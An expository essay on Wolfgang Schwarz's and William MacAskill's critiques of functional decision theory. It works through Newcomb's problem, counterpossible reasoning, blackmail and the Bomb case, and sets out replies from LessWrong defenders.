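# Wolfgang Schwarz's and William MacAskill's critiques of functional decision theory

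## Functional decision theory and its two philosopher critics

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision function (the rule that takes her from beliefs and goals to an act) everywhere that function is computed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation outside the universities, which announced the work in *New paper*. Many people on LessWrong, the main discussion site of the "rationalist" community, take the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists mostly do not. Two philosophers have explained why at length: Wolfgang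 Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), and William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Opponents of FDT were still recommending the two pieces together in June 2026.

### Three ways of supposing an act

All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome, and the examples below use dollars for it. To find the expected utility of an act *a*, she takes each possible outcome *o*, multiplies its utility by its probability on the supposition that she does *a*, and adds up the results:

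EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

The disagreement is over the word "supposing". Write *x* for whatever the agent has observed. In slightly simplified notation, EDT then reads:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

The bar means "given". The agent treats her own act as a piece of news and asks what else she would expect on learning it. She holds fixed what she has observed and lets every correlation between her act and the rest of the world stand, whatever its origin. CDT replaces the news with an intervention:

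EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act from outside, recalculates whatever lies causally downstream and leaves everything else as it was, so the past stays fixed. FDT keeps the intervention and moves it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

Here F is the agent's decision function, and she varies what F returns for the input *x*. Whatever depends on that output also varies, even if it is in the past, and everything else stays fixed. Under CDT and EDT the agent takes the observation *x* as given, while under FDT *x* only determines which output she varies. MacAskill explains the difference in terms of non-causal correlations with the act, none of which matter under CDT, all of which matter under EDT, and some of which matter under FDT.

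### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left the box empty if she expected the agent to take both. Should the agent take only box B or both boxes?

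A follower of EDT judges each choice by what it would indicate about box B. If she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only box B. One-boxers and two-boxers would also take home these amounts on average.

A follower of CDT reasons that the money is already in box B or already missing, so nothing she does now can change the probability *p* that the box is full. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, and she usually finds box B empty.

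Both calculations are correct. One-boxers do leave richer, and each of them leaves behind $1,000 she could have had. A follower of FDT also takes one box and calculates the same expected payoffs, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but she does so by asking what the predictor would have done if her decision function had returned a different answer.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to let the prediction vary with the choice when the choice does not cause it. They call this connection subjunctive dependence. Two events are subjunctively dependent when they depend on the output of the same function, whether or not one causes the other. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, though no signal passes between them. If a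 scribe copies down the display of a calculator in Paris, the copy depends on the same sum through an ordinary causal chain, and they count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

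The predictor in Newcomb's problem falls in the same category as the calculators. She has a model of the agent, whether in her head, on paper or in a computer, and in effect works through the agent's decision before the agent does. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it.

The distinction separates FDT from EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. On the usual reading, a follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The follower of FDT smokes, since a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning. She therefore one-boxes and smokes, though the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently choose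 both. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the case is weak evidence against EDT, because it only works if the agent is unsure of her own desires, and they advise philosophers to give it up. They rest their objection to EDT on other examples.

FDT therefore requires agents to reason about counterpossibles, which are suppositions that could not be true. If a function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so of mathematical necessity, so an agent who asks what would follow if it returned "two boxes" is supposing something impossible. The authors have no general method for working out what follows from such a supposition. They assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on what, and they call constructing such maps perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

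### When the boxes are transparent

FDT and EDT agree in the ordinary Newcomb problem. They disagree in a version that Gary Drescher published in 2006, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both boxes are full. Suppose the agent sees the million.

Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes when they see that both are full, because together the boxes hold $1,001,000 and box B alone holds $1,000,000. A follower of FDT takes only box B and leaves the $1,000 she can see in box A. Even with the money in front of her, she calculates the expected payoff of each output her decision function could return for the input "both full", because the predictor tried to predict that output before deciding whether to fill box B. If the output is "one box", she has a 99% chance of getting $1,000,000 and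 a 1% chance of finding box B empty and taking the $1,000 from box A, for an expected payoff of $990,010. If it is "two boxes", she has a 99% chance of finding box B empty, and her expected payoff is $11,000.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), an older relative of FDT, reaches the same answer by choosing a policy, or plan for responding to possible observations. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility given the agent's beliefs before observing anything.

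Most philosophers think that leaving the $1,000 is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so followers of CDT and EDT would not pay. They therefore cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Many people feel that paying is the rational choice. The payoffs have the same structure as in the transparent boxes, with the rescue in place of the million, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions that differ between the two cases deserve little trust. They allow that gratitude may partly explain the intuition in favor of paying, since an agent who refuses is cheating someone who saved her life.

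### The argument from utility

The main argument of the 2017 paper is that FDT's followers end up with more. In the transparent problem, they almost always see a full box, while followers of CDT and EDT almost always see an empty one. The authors also observe that followers of CDT and EDT, if warned in advance, would bind themselves to take one box, and that a follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B. FDT's followers need neither device because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act.

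Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test, because an agent who follows CDT and expects to meet predictors would, if she could, change herself to follow a different theory in future. Some defenders of CDT accept that result and see nothing irrational in it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd, and ask the reader to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a daughter in case she came to believe the correct theory and did worse in life as a result.

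They give another case against CDT, in which nobody hands out rewards. An agent in Damascus knows that Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city she chooses, and that fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. A follower of FDT stays and saves the money. A follower of CDT compares the two cities as though Death's location were independent of her choice, so whenever she settles on one, she has a reason to prefer the other. She also refuses to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would actually give her a 50% chance of escape, because she thinks she already has at least that chance.

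Defenders of two-boxing traditionally argue that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone can invent a problem that does that. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such problems are easy to invent. A predictor could pay only those who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but that would be no reason to adopt a decision theory that ranks acts alphabetically. They therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor's choice depends on whether the agent takes one box, not on her reasons.

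The definition of fairness is informal, and the authors themselves describe a problem case in which someone punishes anyone who acts as a certain follower of FDT would act. The punishment depends on the act, as fairness requires, but a follower of FDT will always incur it and others may not. The authors have no general way to rule out such problems. They also haven't proved that FDT is superior; they report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses.

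### A referee's report and a forum post

Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, after it had already been through one round of revision. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He does not normally publish his reports. He writes that he made an exception in late 2018 because the paper's authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble "gaining traction in academic philosophy".

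Schwarz keeps that question separate from whether the theory is true. The first half of his post argues that it is false, mainly because it tells a person who is already being blackmailed not to pay. The second half lists six complaints from his report, lightly edited. In his view, a publishable paper makes a significant point, states it clearly, places it correctly in the literature and supports it with coherent arguments, and this one did only the first. He complains, for instance, that the authors ignore similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and that they treat CDT as discredited by cases that most of its defenders do not think it gets wrong. The complaint about Gauthier concerns his book *Morals by Agreement*; the public version of the paper does list a later work of his among its forerunners. Schwarz himself favors CDT. Elsewhere on his blog, he calls two-boxing "clearly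 the right answer" and says that his one worry about CDT is how exactly to formulate it. Still, he had been willing to see the paper published, and thought a few more rounds of major revision could probably have made it publishable.

MacAskill's piece began more casually, when Carl Shulman suggested it as a quick way to get at the disagreement between rationalists and academic decision theorists. MacAskill counts himself among the academics, "though I'm not much of a decision theorist". He apologises for writing more sloppily than he would in a paper and asks readers to take the effort as a sign of respect. He had shown a draft to Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, and he answers some of Demski's comments in the text. He thinks that FDT gives absurd advice in a case he calls Bomb, that it recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, that tiny physical differences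 can reverse its advice, and that there is often no fact about what it recommends.

MacAskill had read Schwarz. He remarks that academic decision theorists had said little about FDT in public and links to one exception. A commenter under his post identifies it as Schwarz's piece and passes on the philosopher John Collins's remark that "causal decision theory" is a misnomer, a point for which Schwarz cites Collins in his first complaint. MacAskill includes another link beside his formula for FDT, referring readers to a "second bullet point" which argues that the probabilities FDT needs cannot exist, since any probability function must assign probability 1 to logical facts and everything they entail. Schwarz makes this argument in his second complaint. An agent who supposes that FDT returns something it does not return is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the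 supposition is false, so her revised degrees of belief break the rules of probability.

On this point, MacAskill is relaying Schwarz's argument, so their agreement is not independent evidence. MacAskill's own main argument that FDT is indeterminate depends on whether there is ever a fact of the matter about two physical processes running the same algorithm, and Schwarz's post contains no similar argument.

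## Whether the theory is specified well enough to give answers

To get any advice from FDT, an agent has to reason about a counterpossible, namely what would have happened if her decision function had returned something it could not return. Schwarz doubts that anyone can say what would follow from this supposition. MacAskill repeats the worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and adds his own objections about predictors and algorithms. If they are right, FDT's well-known answers are guesses about what a finished version of the theory would recommend.

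### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz points out that an agent comparing two options cannot reason from a mathematical falsehood the way mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one, derive a larger one, and reject the supposition because of the contradiction. The agent needs an expected payoff for each option, but in standard logic everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars, so the agent cannot calculate an expected payoff for two-boxing.

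Schwarz says only that FDT is doomed *if* supposition works as it does in these proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly want a more selective kind of supposition, in which one false value changes the prediction and leaves the rest of arithmetic alone, but it is hard to say what "the rest" is. In *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, Jack Thompson takes their example of an impossible world, where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and finds several incompatible ways to imagine it. If nothing else changes, subtracting the same numbers from both sides gives 0 ≠ 0. If addition has an exception for this one pair of numbers, 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336, and sums start to depend on how one groups the numbers. Or perhaps the plus sign stands for another operation. Someone who supposes that FDT recommends two-boxing similarly has to choose whether the theory has an exception for one problem, uses a different procedure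 throughout, or is a different theory with the same name.

Thompson also speculates that the agent could use the explosion to find what FDT recommends. Only a false supposition lets her prove everything, so if she could discard each option from which she can prove 0 = 1, the recommended option would remain. Thompson concedes that nobody has yet written FDT as a formal system in which to run this test, and that failing to prove a system consistent does not show that it is inconsistent. Another problem is that FDT is meant to reach its recommendation by comparing the options, but the test removes the alternatives before she can compare them, so at best it would detect a recommendation that something else had already determined.

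Schwarz's point about incoherent probabilities also undercuts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in the 2017 paper that FDT "borrows" the representation theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved for CDT in 1999. Decision theorists defend expected utility partly through such theorems. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain basic conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

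Schwarz doubts that Joyce's representation theorem can be extended to FDT. Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act, but under FDT this can mean supposing a mathematical falsehood, which makes them incoherent if she remains certain of arithmetic. Joyce also assumes that the agent performs whatever act she supposes, which fails in blackmail cases. If she supposes that FDT tells victims to refuse, a blackmailer who can predict this will probably never make the threat, so she will most likely never refuse anyone. Schwarz considers a representation theorem optional for a new theory, and objects here only because FDT's proponents claim to have one.

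He raises another difficulty that would remain even if the supposition were possible. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event, at a particular time and place, had gone differently. What FDT outputs for a given input isn't tied to a time and place, and it is unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems stay fixed when we suppose a different output. Say that FDT recommends one-boxing when the boxes are transparent, and also recommends paying the driver in Parfit's desert. If the agent supposes that FDT recommends two-boxing instead, does it still recommend paying? If it doesn't, she has to count being left in the desert as a disadvantage of two-boxing. She would then be choosing an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

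Schwarz asks why the agent must suppose something impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Some possible agents do choose A. They may not follow FDT, but he does not see why that would matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this way of putting the question. Their agent asks what would happen if "this very decision process produced a different conclusion", not what would happen if she used a different process. They give a reason in the public version of their paper, in a passage that *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes. If the agent only imagines running another function, a predictor who modelled the function she really runs will still have predicted its real output. She must also imagine that the predictor's answer changed, and she still needs an account of how it would change.

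This reply is weak when the predictor examined the agent in person, because the predictor would have examined something different if the agent had been different. It is stronger in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two people who reason identically decide in separate rooms whether to cooperate. One twin can suppose that she is the kind of person who defects without supposing that the other twin is any different. FDT recommends cooperating because it varies both choices together. Schwarz's substitute would need a further link between the twins to do the same.

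### Whether rival theories share the problem

Demski, whose comments appear under MacAskill's post, agrees that nobody has worked out how to reason about "logical counterfactuals", his term for these suppositions. He says this would seem damning to him if some other theory could avoid the problem, but he thinks none can. One of his reasons was that "physics is math", so a follower of CDT who imagines a physical change is also imagining a mathematical one. Another commenter replied that physicists describe a system by its state and the rules for how the state evolves, and that asking what would happen if the state suddenly changed has a definite answer, even though the change violates the laws of physics. Demski agreed and withdrew that argument.

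Yudkowsky and Soares also charge that followers of CDT imagine the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disputes this, saying that when he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines a person whose decision function outputs one-boxing. He adds that the versions of CDT developed by David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly do not use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog quotes this passage in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) because defenders of FDT still make the charge.

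Demski's argument is stronger for EDT. An agent who can prove which act she will choose gives every other act a probability of zero, and there is no standard way to calculate what to expect given an event with probability zero. This makes EDT hard to apply to agents who know too much about themselves, but FDT as defined is hard to apply to any agent, because it always involves supposing that a fixed function has an output it doesn't have.

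Demski also responds to MacAskill's remark that FDT is less a decision theory than "a promissory note", arguing that CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given, just as FDT takes the logical structure as given. He allows that people may find it easier to believe in a method for learning causal structure than in one for learning logical structure, but he isn't sure that the first really is easier to learn. For example, a robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it simpler to infer that it controls the copy than that the two are causally independent.

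Demski answers the complaint about incoherent probabilities by citing logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It keeps many of the useful properties of ordinary probability without requiring certainty about everything that known facts entail. So far, however, researchers have only been able to derive a form of evidential reasoning from it, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she learned the function's output.

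Bentham's Bulldog explains why conditioning on the algorithm's output does not work. Suppose a predictor fills box B only if the agent lacks a gene that tends to accompany two-boxing. If the agent learned that her algorithm one-boxes, she would think that she probably lacked the gene and that box B was full. She would therefore one-box, although FDT is meant to ignore correlations like this. For the same reason, she would refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Counting only correlations with other algorithms would not help. If an algorithm checked for the lesion and damaged the health of anyone who had it, she would still refuse to smoke. FDT needs a connection between functions that is neither causal nor merely statistical, and nobody has defined one.

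Demski would rather explain these ideas through UDT. He describes FDT as an umbrella term that was vague partly by design, and says that UDT is well defined for any problem that can be written as a single-player game. The player chooses a policy for the whole game, so she never has to suppose that a function returns a value it does not return. This leaves out multiplayer games and logical uncertainty, and Demski acknowledges that logical uncertainty was a major motivation for such theories. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) treats FDT as advice about what to commit to in advance, but similarly concedes in a footnote that an agent still needs the correct counterfactuals when she meets someone who is similar but not identical to her.

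### Predictors who don't run the agent's algorithm

MacAskill's arguments about predictors are new, but his discussion of impossible worlds partly repeats Schwarz's. He says that if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, either every proposition would be true or mathematics as a whole would be radically different. He adds that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the agent would be imagining a valueless world without atoms or boxes to choose between.

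In the 2017 paper, the predictor has a model of the agent. MacAskill observes that she could manage without one. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and she only checks the agent's nationality. Perhaps she knows how the agent chose in the past, or has painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. She doesn't have to be very reliable either. If she is right with probability *q*, one-boxing is better news than two-boxing when

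q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which is true whenever *q* is above 50.05%. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT presumably treats the correlation as it treats the lesion and recommends both boxes. MacAskill thinks that the vast majority of possible predictors are like this. FDT would therefore two-box in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

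Several commenters replied that two-boxing is obviously correct if the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. They have a point, because an agent who knows she is Scottish learns nothing more about box B from her own choice, so a follower of EDT would take both boxes too. A hidden gene is a better example for MacAskill, because the agent then learns something she didn't know from her choice, and EDT and FDT disagree.

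Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its initial motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions. Many one-boxers may see it that way, but Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to treat predictors and lesions differently, so they can accept two-boxing in these cases more easily than MacAskill suggests.

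Demski himself is less comfortable with it. He shares the intuition that FDT two-boxes too often, and would like a future account of logical counterfactuals to fix this. He also thinks nationality might matter after all. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that is connected with why the agent two-boxes. When she supposes that she one-boxes, perhaps she should suppose that the others who grew up with it do too, which would slightly change the statistics the predictor relies on. Whether she should depends on the missing account of logical counterfactuals.

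### Sharp switches

MacAskill then describes a physical process, like the lesion, that gives people a tendency to one-box and also causes money to be in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. But if the process works through another person, who checks whether the agent has it and fills the box if so, that person is making a prediction, and a follower of FDT will presumably want to one-box. There are many cases in between, such as one where the person only half understands what she is doing. MacAskill also imagines making the process itself gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. FDT's advice must flip at some point, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make the difference.

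A commenter who worked at MIRI disputed the first example, arguing that the process is still upstream of the agent's decision even if another person inspects it, so FDT would recommend two-boxing both times. This seems to be the better reading of FDT, but it does not resolve the second example, where the process slowly becomes a model of the agent.

The commenter's other reply was that decisions often change suddenly. If one of two hotels raises its price a little at a time, a traveller will at some point switch to the other. Demski likewise says that any theory that maximises expected utility has such switches, including CDT. But the traveller is indifferent between the hotels at the moment she switches, so very little depends on the last penny. FDT's switch is equally harmless only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the difference that the agent's output makes to the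 probability that box B is full. The advantage of one-boxing is then

d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If *d* rises smoothly from zero, the advice switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at *d* = 0.001, where both choices are worth the same. If dependence is all or nothing, *d* jumps from 0 to 0.98 for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence, which suggests that it comes in degrees. But they give no general way to measure it, so MacAskill's objection is no stronger than his complaint that the theory is unfinished.

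### The two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators that work out the same sum. MacAskill asks how anyone could tell that two calculators run the same algorithm. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign means what it usually means, the foreign calculator works out each sum and returns the negative of the answer, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the algorithm is the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm it runs.

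He says the same of an agent and a predictor who simulates her. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how we interpret its output, and she should one-box if it does and two-box if it doesn't.

One commenter replied that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning that one can translate either's outputs into the other's, and that it doesn't matter whether they are "the same", just as an agent can still recognise her choice if her simulation answers in French. MacAskill's post already contains a response. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and there can be many such mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to suppose a different economy whenever she supposed a different output, even though the economy has nothing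 to do with her choice of boxes.

Demski agrees that a successful account of computation must not have this consequence, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks he needs an account anyway, because whether an organism is suffering depends on which computation is running, whatever the organism is made of. People who share his view of the mind therefore have a reason to expect that such an account can be found, but FDT is incomplete until it is.

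### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026, a defender of FDT proposed a version that does not wait. "Pragmatic FDT" leaves open what makes two algorithms the same and drops the theory of impossible worlds. The agent acts only on mappings that she can build and check. Suppose her decision function is *f* and some process in the world computes *g*. A mapping φ translates the inputs and outputs of *f* into those of *g*, and it is correct if

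φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

In other words, translating her output gives the same result as translating her input and letting the other process respond to it.

In this procedure, the agent first finds the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then searches for mappings between her own decision process and parts of the world. For each mapping, she works out which choice would be best if the other process followed hers, allowing for the probability that the mapping is false. Finally, she acts on the best mapping if doing so has higher expected utility than the act CDT recommends, and otherwise follows CDT.

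In Newcomb's problem, suppose she is 99% sure that the predictor's simulation matches her. Leaving that match aside, she gives box B a 1% chance of being full, because she thinks the predictor would expect a follower of CDT to two-box. In the first step, CDT recommends taking both boxes, which is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. In the second, she finds the mapping between her choice and the simulation's. In the third, she calculates that one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $990,100. This is more than $11,000, so in the fourth she takes only box B. If the predictor had looked for a gene instead, she would have found no mapping, since nobody has seen a gene change with a person's decision, and she would have taken both boxes.

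However, the first step can cause trouble if she starts out more than 99.9% confident that box B is full. Under CDT, two-boxing is then worth over $1,000,000, while one-boxing can never be worth more than $1,000,000. Taken literally, the procedure requires her to two-box even if she is certain that the predictor has simulated her perfectly.

The calculators are an easier case, because the mapping keeps the inputs the same and only adds or removes the minus sign in the outputs. It works for every sum, so anyone who can read one calculator can predict the other, whatever the sign means in the foreign land. The economy no longer matters, because nobody has found a mapping to it that an agent could use. Mappings must be checked, since one that covers only a single choice is easy to construct. If the labels can be assigned freely, "one box" can correspond to "two boxes" as easily as to "one box",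 and ruling out the wrong translation takes evidence from many cases. The proposal relies on ordinary methods to get that evidence, such as searching for inputs on which the two processes disagree, or using randomised trials to find out whether a predictor is tracking people's decisions or only their genes.

Pragmatic FDT also allows sharp changes in what it recommends. The agent two-boxes if the predictor relies on her nationality and one-boxes if the predictor simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes inside it and two-boxes outside it.

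It is doubtful whether this is still FDT. The agent can still steer some things that she does not cause, and she still cooperates with her twin. But Yudkowsky and Soares offered FDT as a replacement for CDT, and this proposal uses CDT by default. Two agents facing the same decision can also be right to choose differently if one is better at finding mappings. An agent who is going to one-box still has to consider what the simulation would have done if she had two-boxed. The proposal fixes in advance what she may vary, which stops her from following that thought to a contradiction, but its author admits that a predictor who rewarded her for choosing her second-best option would defeat the proposal.

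## Whether its verdicts are wrong and whether its followers do better

Even if someone completed FDT and it gave the answers Yudkowsky and Soares expect, Schwarz and MacAskill would reject it because they think those answers are wrong. They also doubt that its followers end up better off.

### Paying a blackmailer

Schwarz begins with Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. If Donald refuses to buy her silence and exposes her as a blackmailer, both of them suffer, so he would rather pay. Stormy knows this, which gives her a reason to blackmail him. She would not blackmail him if she expected him to expose her even though he would suffer too.

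In Schwarz's simpler version of the case, an agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. The agent is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Under FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz asks how that is relevant when the blackmailer has already threatened her.

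He immediately concedes that this is "not much of an objection". He thinks she would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think she would be irrational to pay. Neither side can prove its judgement from premises that both accept.

FDT doesn't refuse every blackmailer, however. Schwarz gives no probabilities, but it is easy to work out what his example requires. Let *d* be the demand and *H* the harm if the agent refuses. Let *p* be her chance of receiving a threat if she is disposed to pay, and *q* her chance if she is disposed to refuse. Before any threat, she expects to lose *p* × *d* as a payer and *q* × *H* as a refuser, so refusing is the better policy only if

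q × H < p × d

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay him $1, refusing is the better policy only when he threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If he threatens 1% of them, a refuser expects to lose $10,000 and a payer $1, so FDT recommends paying.

A commenter called James raised this point under Schwarz's post in October 2022, as one of the post's "major mistakes". Schwarz answered that a blackmailer can be imperfect but still reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. He is right, and that is enough for his example to work. James had quoted Schwarz's description of the blackmailer without the words "but extremely reliable", so Schwarz may have added them later.

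### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill does specify how reliable his predictor is. In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, simulated the agent and would put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

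FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's decision function returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. Some commenters doubted whether the agent should trust the note, but the argument doesn't depend on the note. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) retells the case with both boxes transparent.

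MacAskill reacts to Bomb much as Schwarz reacts to Blackmail, but he also derives a principle from it, called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory and thinks that any form of FDT will violate it, so he sees little reason to repair FDT's other problems. He answers the possible objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain about the world by arguing that people are certain of whatever belongs to their evidence, and that a very similar principle could cover near-certainty.

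Guaranteed Payoffs assumes that how an agent came to face her options has no bearing on which one she should take, and defenders of FDT deny this. In 2020, after a reader showed him a reply by the LessWrong user dxu, Schwarz wrote that he thinks such circumstances are generally irrelevant, that FDT implies otherwise, and that he had found no convincing argument against his view. MacAskill's principle gives someone who rejects that view no new reason to accept it, so Schwarz's more modest assessment of the objection seems right. The principle also applies to cases where following it is much less attractive.

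### Judging the policy by its odds

Demski's defence of taking Left relies on prior-optimality, which means judging a choice by the expected utility of the policy behind it, as calculated before the agent learns which situation she is in. MacAskill does not do this calculation. Let *L* be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death. An agent whose policy is to take Left meets a bomb only when the predictor errs, so she expects to lose *L* × 10⁻²⁴. An agent whose policy is to take Right always loses $100. Left is therefore the better policy if

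L < $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶

The LessWrong writer Heighn gives the same threshold in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022). If the agent values her life at $1,000,000, as Heighn supposes, the risk of taking Left has an expected cost of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar.

Demski compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who calls a bet irrational after losing it at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents end up in it, and that we should judge them on how well they do across that whole setup. Another commenter, Vaniver, who worked at MIRI, likened MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

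The gambler and the passengers in these comparisons can no longer do anything about their bad luck, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the other box. Vaniver's second example is closer to Bomb. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. Either can refuse to pay after losing, but the predictor pays only after predicting that the agent would have paid if she had lost. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps her dollar when she loses, so the predictor doesn't pay her when she wins.

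An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs loses more in Parfit's hitchhiker, the case of the driver in the desert. She would refuse to pay once she was in the city, so the driver will probably leave her behind. Suppose again that her life is worth $1,000,000. Given the driver's 99% accuracy, her expected payoff is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 if she is disposed to pay the $1,000, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 if she is disposed to refuse. Heighn considers taking Left in Bomb just as rational as paying the driver.

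The two cases have the same structure but differ in what the agent gets for her sacrifice. The hitchhiker pays $1,000 and is alive because she is someone who pays. The agent who burns to death has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left, since only the agents for whom the predictor was right saved $100. A person could therefore think it rational to pay the driver and still refuse to burn, but she could not defend this combination by appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs, which forbids both paying and burning.

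One commenter suspected that Bomb is persuasive largely because the death is so horrible. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them alive, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less accurate. With a 1% error rate, a policy of taking Left would cost $10 on average and a policy of taking Right would cost $100. An agent who saw the fine and took Left would still violate the principle by choosing to lose $1,000 instead of $100, but that choice is much easier to accept.

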